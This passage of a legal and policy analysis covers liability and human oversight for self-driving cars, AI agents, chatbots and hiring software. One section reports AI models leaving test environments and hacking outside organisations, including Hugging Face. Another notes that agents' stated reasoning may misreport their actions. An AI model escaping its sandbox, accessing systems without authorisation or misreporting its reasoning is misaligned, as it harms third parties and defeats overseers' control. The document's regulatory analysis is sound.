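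Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, it asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or lower damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation filed briefs supporting it in July. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

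The punitive damages seem more vulnerable. Florida sets a very high bar for them, which Tesla describes as a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on what Tesla calls a materially identical record. Tesla also argues for a cap of three times the compensation. If the court applied that cap to Tesla's $42.57 million share, the punitive award would fall to $127.71 million and the total to about $170 million. If it used the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the punitive award would stand. The appeals court hearing this case could also remove the punitive damages without changing the 67–33 split.

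A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, Electrek reports.

### Britain assigns the duty in advance

The Florida jury divided the blame six years after the crash, whereas the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a journey begins.

Under the Act, the government authorises particular cars to drive themselves. A car qualifies only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching it or the road, ready to step in. Each authorised car has an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which must make sure the car still meets this test. The government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information.

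The *user-in-charge* is a person who sits where she could take the controls while the car drives itself. She cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, so she commits no offence if it runs a red light. She must still be fit to drive, because the car can issue a *transition demand*, which gives her a set period to take over. The car must keep driving safely during that period and must handle the situation safely if she does not respond.

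Robotaxis and similar vehicles may have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator then has to oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns, and the people inside are only passengers.

The Act will also restrict how companies advertise cars that lack authorisation, so that buyers do not mistake driver assistance for self-driving. The NTSB warned in its Tempe report that names such as Autopilot can add to this confusion.

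Most of the scheme has not started. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but authorisation, the immunity and operators' licences all need detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. It brought forward to spring 2026 a separate permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus services without a safety driver. On that timetable, no private motorist in Britain has the immunity yet, and anyone using a driver-assistance system is still fully responsible for the driving.

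### Three seconds after the demand

Suppose the scheme is in force and a woman is looking at the scenery while her authorised car drives itself along a motorway. The car detects roadworks and gives her ten seconds to take over. Three seconds later, it hits a stationary van. Who is to blame depends on what she did in those three seconds. The table shows the possible outcomes, along with two variations on the case.

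| What happened | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| She had not yet touched the controls | The company. Her immunity lasts until the ten seconds are over |
| She took the wheel after two seconds and steered into the van | She does, because she had become the driver again |
| She ignored the demand, and the crash came after twelve seconds | She may, because her immunity had ended. The company may also be at fault if the car could not stop safely |
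| She was a passenger in a robotaxi with no user-in-charge | The company and the licensed operator, each for its own duties |

In the first two rows, a woman who reacts quickly is worse off than one who does nothing, because she takes on a driver's duties with one second left while the other is safe from prosecution. British law gives her some protection, because a charge of careless driving compares her with a competent and careful driver in the same circumstances, and even that driver would not drive well with a second's notice. But she would depend on a prosecutor or court accepting that argument. It would be fairer to presume that any crash shortly after she takes the wheel results from the situation the car put her in, unless she clearly made it worse.

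The rules also need precise records. In Tempe, the alarm and the driver's touch on the wheel were 0.18 seconds apart, and a slight communication delay left investigators unsure whether the car had begun to slow down before she took control. A system for deciding who was driving when should record the demand to take over, the driver's first touch and the change of control using the same clock. The company will normally hold those records, so the regulator and the driver need access to them.

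### The drivers who would still be responsible

The British immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. Both had to watch the road, Vasquez for Uber and McGee while using Autopilot, so neither car was driving itself in the Act's sense. The duty moves to the company only once it can show that nobody has to watch the road.

For cars above that line, moving the duty is fairer than leaving it with the human. The user-in-charge cannot inspect the software or decide when it will ask for help, and the law allows her to stop monitoring. Punishing her when the car runs a red light would hold her responsible for something she didn't do and had no duty to prevent.

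Below the line, keeping the duty with the driver makes it clear who has to watch the road, and a driver who did so would have prevented both crashes. But giving people the duty does not make them attentive. Uber's safety drivers had training, a ban on phones and the threat of dismissal, and Uber still caught 18 of them breaking the rules, even though it checked only occasionally. Leaving the whole duty with the driver also rewards a company for stopping just short of the line, because it can sell a car that steers for hours at a time and still blame the owner, as the driver, whenever something goes wrong.

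Dividing blame by percentage suits Level 2 cars better. The Florida jury held McGee mainly responsible but still found Tesla partly liable for what it could have designed differently. The drawback is uncertainty, since Tesla could not have known in 2019 whether its share would be 33 per cent or nothing. Legislators could reduce that uncertainty by specifying how a Level 2 car must check the driver's attention.

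The harder objection to making duty follow control is that control does not pass cleanly between software and driver. During a handover, the software may be reaching its limits while the driver is still working out what is happening. In Tempe, the software delayed braking for one second so that Vasquez could step in, but she was only just looking up, and in practice nobody was in control. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

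The British Act closes this gap legally by keeping the company responsible until the handover period ends or the person takes over. It cannot guarantee that the car will drive safely in the meantime, especially if a failed sensor triggered the demand. The company should still bear that risk because it can make the car issue the demand earlier, slow down while waiting or use a second set of sensors, and a driver looking at the scenery can do none of these. The driver's responsibility should begin when they have had enough time to understand the road. Regulators will have to measure that time with ordinary drivers, including tired ones, before they decide how many seconds a car must give.

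## AI agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment card, with limited human direction. It may compare flights, fill in forms and pay for a ticket before the user has read the first result. Nobody can check all of those actions properly, so someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask.

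### Four hours of approvals a day

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each one, only ten seconds more than the bank clerk spent on the roof loan. The employee would need four hours and ten minutes a day. Ten such agents would need nearly 42 hours of review a day, which is more than five people could do in eight-hour shifts.

Approvals also slow the agent down. If booking a business trip takes 50 actions, approving them at 30 seconds each takes 25 minutes, and many employees could book the trip themselves in that time.

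Some failures become visible only across many actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to demand, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave staff steep discounts when they asked, and had lost money by the end of the month. The sums were trivial and models have improved since then, but the problem for reviewers remains, because any one discount may be good business and a reviewer can tell only from the month's accounts that there were too many.

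Small errors can also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of completing a 50-step task without an error.

### Singapore puts the deployer in charge

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Singapore's digital minister launched a governance framework for AI agents, which offers guidance to organisations that deploy them. The digital ministry (MDDI) emphasises in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that humans are "ultimately accountable". The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, then updated it on 5 June.

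IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts:

- *Assess and limit the risks first.* Choose tasks that suit an agent, and give it only the tools and data it needs.
- *Make people meaningfully accountable.* Divide the duties, and decide which actions need a person's approval.
- *Use technical controls.* Test the agent before launch, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
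- *Help users act responsibly.* Tell them what the agent can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong, and train those who use it in their work.

IMDA describes a supply chain that runs from model developers to end users, much like the Coalition for Secure AI's layered framework. But IMDA writes for the deployer, so it mostly presents suppliers' duties as things the deployer should ask for.

| Party | Main duties |
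|---|---|
| Model developers and other suppliers | Disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data; offer security features such as logs and a separate identity for each agent |
| The deployer's leaders | Decide what agents may be used for, which data they may reach and how staff escalate problems |
| The deployer's product team | Set requirements, test and monitor the agent, teach users |
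| The deployer's security team | Set basic safeguards and run simulated attacks |
| Users | Follow the policies, attend training, report faults |

If a supplier will not provide enough information or control, IMDA suggests that the deployer consider another product or restrict what the agent does. This gives the deployer a duty that fits fairly well with what it controls, because it can always give the agent less access.

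IMDA's treatment of individuals is less convincing. It holds accountable both the organisations that deploy agents and "the humans who oversee them", without separating the two. An employee who approved one of 500 actions could therefore be blamed for limits that her managers chose. IMDA also suggests that organisations might ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

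### Which actions should wait

IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data and making a final decision in healthcare, while irreversible ones include permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a check, for instance when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

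If 25 of the 500 daily actions met these tests, the employee could spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour and a quarter.

Dayos, a software company whose practice IMDA describes, decides how much its AI agent may do by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes. The division is sensible, but the case study gives no error rates, so it cannot show whether the engineers' approvals catch mistakes.

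Asking for fewer approvals should reduce fatigue, but reviewers may still approve the remaining requests without checking them properly. IMDA advises organisations to keep each request short and state the risk clearly. For high-risk actions, organisations can require a written reason for both approvals and rejections, so that rejecting doesn't take more effort than approving. They should also train reviewers to recognise the agent's typical failures. X0PA, a recruitment software company, teaches recruiters that its agents may misread unusual careers, a warning that could have helped the applicant with the two-year gap.

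Version 1.5 also advises organisations to track how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. As with the aid office's logs, a low override rate or quick responses could mean that reviewers are approving carelessly or that the agent is performing well. Planted errors would help distinguish the two, but IMDA's examples of what to measure do not include them.

Companies can also reduce fatigue by letting one approval cover many actions. In Tencent's coding assistant, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The assistant can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. This saves clicks, but one hurried approval may cover hundreds of later actions. The first request therefore deserves much more than 30 seconds.

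### What Article 14 takes for granted

Legislators designed the EU's binding oversight rules before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14's list of what an overseer must be able to do assumes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents.

The duty to let a person monitor an AI system assumes that the person can follow its behaviour as it happens. An agent may act too fast for that, especially if it passes parts of the task to other agents. People also have limited insight into how an agent reaches its decisions.

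Stopping an agent is also hard. Somebody has to choose the trigger for an automatic kill switch in advance, which is difficult when the agent works in situations nobody planned for. The Act requires the system to halt in a safe state, but an agent that stops halfway through a booking may leave a traveller with a flight and no hotel.

A company can reverse an agent's action only if it can restore the earlier state. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot unsend an email to a customer.

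These difficulties are real, but they do not prove that Article 14 is wrong. The Act requires these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and a provider can design an agent that gives overseers more of them. For example, the agent could hold every payment for ten minutes or save emails as drafts. If nobody can find a way to stop a particular agent safely, that may be a reason not to use it for high-risk work. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that such oversight makes an agent less useful, since its main value is that it works without constant direction. The law can reasonably require companies to accept some of that loss when the agent decides who gets a job.

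Their criticism of the information rules is harder to answer. As with recruitment tools, an agent's provider may know too little about the underlying model, and the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough detail. The developer also cannot foresee every risk, because some arise only when a customer connects the model to particular tools.

The deployer's duties may also be too passive. Gardhouse and colleagues read the monitoring duty in Article 26 as requiring "only passive observation", followed by suspension if a risk appears. They add that deployers' general duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight measures.

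Article 26 expects deployers to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, so an instruction to have a person approve every payment probably binds them. But this duty depends on the provider's instructions, and the provider of an agent may not know which databases and accounts the deployer will connect. If the instructions don't cover payments, a deployer watching a dashboard might not notice a problem and suspend the agent until it had taken 500 actions.

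### Setting the limits before the agent starts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the oversight work before the agent acts. The "principal", the person the agent works for, writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions. Escalation conditions are the circumstances in which the agent must hand a decision back to a person.

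The principal first specifies the agenda. The agent then plans and acts within it, and afterwards the principal inspects the records and improves the agenda for next time. People can still intervene while the agent is working, but mainly when an escalation condition is met.

Delegating to an AI agent is similar to delegating to an employee, but an employee learns what the organisation cares about from training and conversation, and the manager can ask whether she has understood. Baum and colleagues think neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so the person delegating has to write down purposes that an employee would take for granted. They borrow the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but fails its owner, who wanted to get home safely rather than quickly.

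Parts of this already exist. In another of IMDA's case studies, the data privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum amount it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records the attempt.

### A business trip to Milan

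Baum and colleagues develop their proposal using the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Travel booking is a useful second example because the agent spends money and some bookings are final. An agent sold only for booking trips would not normally be a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 would not set its limits.

Suppose a company sends an engineer to a 9 a.m. meeting in Milan on Tuesday. The company's travel manager and the engineer each set part of the agenda.

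| Part of the agenda | Example | Who sets it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Economy class only | Travel manager | The booking software hides other fares |
| Constraint | At most €900 per trip | Travel manager | The payment card declines anything above the limit |
| Value | Being rested for the meeting matters more than saving €50 | Engineer | The agent's own planning |
| Escalation condition | Ask before any non-refundable payment, or if the cost rises more than 10 per cent above the plan | Travel manager | The software holds the payment |

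The agent proposes a €220 flight on Monday afternoon, one night in a €160 hotel and €30 of train travel, for a total of €410. The engineer spends three minutes reviewing the plan and sees that the hotel is an hour from the meeting, so she switches to a nearby hotel at the same price. IMDA recommends this kind of editing for complex requests, where a yes or no may be less useful.

The agent then works alone. The hotel sells out, so the agent books another nearby for €190. The total rises to €440, about 7 per cent above the plan, so the agent does not need to ask for approval. The only remaining flight ticket is non-refundable, so the agent holds the payment until the engineer agrees. After the trip, the travel manager can compare the plan, the bookings and the card statement.

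If the company books ten trips like this a day, the agent takes the same 500 actions as before. People spend 30 minutes reviewing the plans, 20 minutes answering one two-minute question per trip, and 20 minutes checking past bookings. Oversight takes 70 minutes a day instead of 250.

Some of the four kinds of limit are stronger than others. IMDA prefers controls built into the system to written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". The €900 limit should therefore be set on the card itself. The card cannot enforce the engineer's wish to be rested, so she has to rely on the agent to interpret that wish well, and to notice any misinterpretation herself when she reads the plan.

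### Who answers for the limits

Baum and colleagues hold the principal answerable for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability, and it concerns accountability rather than liability.

In their example, one person deploys the agent and writes its agenda. In the Milan case these roles are split, so each party should answer for the limits it could set or enforce. Their proposal names four kinds of failure, which might look like this:

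- *Specification.* The company never told the agent to check whether travellers need a visa. The travel manager should have included this rule, because it applies to every trip.
- *Translation.* The travel manager asked for a limit of €900 per trip, but the software applied it to each booking. Whoever configured the software should answer for the mistake.
- *Compliance.* The agent bought a non-refundable ticket without asking, although the condition was set correctly. The software company should answer for selling a hold on payments that did not work.
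- *Inspection.* The records showed four missed connections in a month, and nobody looked. The company should answer for this, since it decides whether anyone has time to read them.

The engineer is responsible for what she told the agent about her trip and for the changes she made to the plan. She should not be responsible for the card limit or the broken hold, even though her name is on the ticket.

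Baum and colleagues consider the objection that this leaves too much to luck. Two travel managers could write identical limits, and only one manager's agent might strand an engineer in Milan. Blaming that manager seems harsh, but it is less harsh to ask her to explain and correct the limits, since she is better placed to do so than anyone else.

Another objection, drawn from the analysis of kill switches, is that if people cannot foresee every situation in which an agent should stop, they cannot write every escalation condition either. Some limits avoid this problem. The card caps the loss on a trip at €900, whether the cause is a bad plan, a false website or a software fault. But no similar cap limits the harm if the agent tells a hotel that the engineer is in Milan for a confidential merger. It is safer to prevent such harms by keeping the information from the agent.

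The paper acknowledges that its proposal could also create an illusion of control. A company may write twenty pages of values and then approve every plan in ten seconds. The inspection phase is also weak because it relies partly on the agent's justifications for its choices. IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the travel manager should trust the card statement over the agent's account of it. The paper is philosophical and reports no experiment. A company could test the idea by planting bad hotels in a sample of plans and counting how many its travellers notice.

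### When an agent leaves the test environment

Developers also need limits for agents they have not yet released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

On 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including those used in agents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as loss of control and cyber offence. Later in August,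 Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies.

The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's requests to developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

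Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A breach can cost a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers is punishable in itself.

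The main legal doubt is whether the Act applies to such tests, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over either incident, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

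The practical argument for the lawyers' reading is that developers have to find out what a model can do before they release it, and a company that fears a fine may test less or keep quiet about what went wrong. The Commission could reply that it wants secure tests, not fewer of them. The EU's code of practice partly supports the Commission's position because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the code's risk assessments should inform decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it. But the code is voluntary, so it cannot determine how far the Act's exemption extends.

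In an internal test, responsibility clearly falls on the developer, because the same company builds the model, runs it and chooses the environment. There is no separate deployer or user to share the blame, and the organisations affected had no say in the test. That is a strong reason for the law to cover these tests, but its present wording may not. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot use the Act to penalise a breach that happens before release, and legislators would have to decide whether a research exemption should still apply once a test reaches someone else's computers.

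## Who pays when oversight fails

If the European Commission fines a company whose agent broke into someone else's computers, the money goes to public funds. The owner of the computers still has to bear the cost or claim it from somebody. Liability law determines who must compensate the victim, and it is separate from the regulatory duties each party must meet. The supermarket chain could breach its duty to support its recruiters without causing a loss that any court would compensate. A company can also owe compensation for an AI system's mistake without breaking any rule on AI, as Air Canada found in 2024.

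### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day, bought another on 16 November for the return journey, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its answer had linked to the correct policy.

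In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Under that law, a company pays if it carelessly makes a false statement and a customer reasonably relies on it and loses money.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why the customer, Moffatt, should have checked the chatbot's answer against the linked page. Air Canada had in effect expected Moffatt to oversee the chatbot, without explaining why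 one part of its website deserved more trust than another.

Rivers awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it gives little guidance on how carefully a company must test a chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and no software supplier took part in the case. The airline's defence based on contract terms failed because it did not produce those terms. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. Air Canada lost partly because it did not supply these records, which it was best placed to provide.

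### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Moffatt brought a claim against the deployer, whereas Derek Mobley sued a provider, the software company Workday. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform since 2017 and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

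American discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that if employers delegate a traditional task such as rejecting applicants to another company, that company can be liable as their agent, whether it uses software or people to do it.

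Lin tested the theory with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know this. The employers do not intend to discriminate, so if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

But she reasoned that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. By this test, the vendor of the software that scored the woman with the two-year career gap would probably be an agent if the supermarket chain let the score decide who was rejected, while the vendor of a database that only stored her CV would not be one.

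Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. At that stage, she had to decide only whether Mobley's allegations were plausible.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for this step is low. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the court allowed claims under California law as well, because Workday has its headquarters there. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex,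 age and disability. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it only supplies software and that each employer's own recruiters choose whom to reject. How carefully those recruiters review applications could therefore affect who pays. If they weigh each application themselves, the employers have delegated little and Workday has a good argument. If they approve whatever the software proposes, Workday looks much more like the agent in Lin's order. This means a vendor could benefit from token human review, unless the court asks how often recruiters overrule the software.

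Workday also argues that applicants reported the same mix of rejection and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair criticism of relying on rejections alone, because most applicants for most jobs fail. The plaintiffs need to compare success rates by age, but Workday says the data exchanged before trial do not contain ages. The comparison would require the ages of successful applicants as well as those of the 15,000 people who joined the case.

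An employer can still be liable when its vendor is treated as an agent. Lin's order repeats the rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has explicitly barred employers from citing their use of an automated tool as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. The state's human rights commission may still consider an employer's tests for bias.

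### Europe's rules for defective software

The EU has had rules on liability for defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces them, expressly covers software and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

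Suppose a European hospital's sepsis-detection software gives no alert for a patient with a fever and a fast pulse, and the patient suffers organ damage. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, he must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive helps him with the evidence.

If an injured person suing a company presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results for patients recovering from surgery. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered,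 or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A breach of the AI Act's oversight requirements could therefore help the person's claim, once those requirements apply.

Another presumption requires courts to presume causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Htin's description in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* omits this second condition, so it slightly overstates how much the presumption helps claimants. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. For example, it might show that the software performed as well as anyone was entitled to expect, since even good sepsis software misses some patients.

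The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the woman with the career gap and the man whose bank refused him a roof loan would have to rely on other law, such as equality or data protection law. The directive also does not normally make the deployer liable. If the software did give an alert, but the hospital had left one doctor with forty patients and she dismissed it in seconds, the patient would have to claim against the hospital under national law.

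The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and plans no successor (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The new help with evidence therefore goes to victims of defective products but not to victims of careless use, although much of the failure in human oversight comes from workload, training and staffing.

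Even injured people cannot all use the new rules immediately. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so software already on sale by then stays under the old rules. Member states have until the same date to pass national laws implementing it. If a country is late, a claimant cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough.

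### How much care is enough?

A claim for negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care. American courts often use a formula named after Learned Hand, a judge who in 1947 considered whether a barge owner should have kept a man on board. The barge had broken loose while he was away. Under the formula, a precaution is due if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

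*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a review costs €2 per decision and removes a 0.1 per cent chance of a €5,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.001 × €5,000, or €5. Because the review costs less than the expected loss, a company that skips it is negligent.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer removes the whole risk. Htin objects that a person's mere presence does little for safety, and the experiments on planted errors support this. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors, about the same rate as the physicians who checked draft messages, removes only €1.50 of the €5. At €2 each, her reviews are worth their cost only if she catches more than 40 per cent of the errors, and she must catch even more if she also overrides correct decisions.

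This does not excuse the company from taking care, because it may have better precautions available. The table uses invented figures to compare three precautions, each applied on its own to the same €5 risk.

| Precaution | Cost per decision | Share of risk removed | Expected loss avoided | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review | €2.00 | 30% | €1.50 | No |
| Slower review with better information | €3.00 | 80% | €4.00 | Yes |
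| Repair by the software company | €0.10 | 50% | €2.50 | Yes |

The repair is cheap because the software company spreads a one-time cost of €50,000 over 500,000 decisions. Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which here is the software company. Once it has made the repair, the remaining expected loss is €2.50. The slower review would remove €2 of that but cost €3, so the deployer is no longer obliged to carry it out. The deployer's duty of reasonable care therefore depends on what the provider has already done, which the deployer may not know.

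The formula can also leave nobody liable. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, its doctors cannot check the results. To address this, Htin would presume the developer negligent when a harm cannot be explained, unless the developer followed a recognised standard such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the software. The exception is too generous, though, because a developer can follow a good risk process and still sell a product that nobody can supervise.

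Courts count the victim's loss as *L*, but a company may count only what it expects to pay, because it has a financial reason to do so. If one victim in ten claims compensation, the €5 risk costs the company 50 cents, and it saves money by skipping a €2 review that would remove the whole risk. Moffatt exchanged emails with Air Canada for months and then went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, where many people would have given up. Fines can partly correct this problem because a regulator can act even when no victim claims compensation.

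### Nobody kept the settings

A court can apply these tests only if someone can reconstruct what happened. Ana Jankov and Piernot argued in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (25 November 2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs.

They describe a decision as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different organisations. Companies commonly log what went into an AI service and what came out, but often not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds, or the processing that turned the model's answer into a result. Suppliers also update or replace hosted models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

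In the roof-loan case, the bank might be able to show that it sent the man's details to the scoring software in April and received a recommendation to refuse. If he sues in December, the bank may not be able to tell whether the old debt, a stricter threshold or a new model version led to that recommendation. The clerk who confirmed the refusal cannot explain it either, because she saw only the score and the recommendation.

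Disclosure rules do not solve this, since a court cannot order a company to hand over a record that nobody made. They could even give a company a reason to record less. But Air Canada's experience suggests that having no records is also risky, because a court may accept the claimant's version when the defendant has no evidence. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, go further and want liability to be the main way of regulating AI. They argue that it would require firms to know what their inputs were and how to retrain a system after a breach. That works only if courts hold missing records against the company that could have kept them, because keeping none remains cheaper if the victim bears the consequences.

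The problem gets worse over time because deployers can delete their logs. The AI Act requires them to keep logs for at least six months, and Europe's draft logging standard may add detail about what those logs contain. The classes proposed in the Workday case cover applications over six years. An employer that deleted its logs after six months would have none for most of that period.

### What a contract can move

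A deployer can use its contract with the provider to settle, before any dispute, who bears the cost and who keeps the evidence. Contracts usually assign the cost through an indemnity, a promise by one company to reimburse the other. Suppose the supermarket chain has to pay €200,000 to applicants whom the software wrongly marked down, and its licence from the software company costs €40,000 a year.

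| Term in the contract | Software company reimburses | Chain bears |
|---|---|---|
| Full indemnity | €200,000 | Nothing |
| Indemnity capped at one year's fee | €40,000 | €160,000 |
| Indemnity that excludes decisions approved by the chain's staff | Nothing | €200,000 |

Under the third term, the employer would pay for a fault in the software because its recruiter gave her approval. A lawyer who had never watched her work might find this reasonable, because a person did make the final decision. A chain that agrees to the term should at least know how many bad scores its recruiters catch.

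These contract terms only determine which party in the chain finally pays. They do not bind the applicants, who can still claim against those parties, and the product liability directive does not let a manufacturer use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

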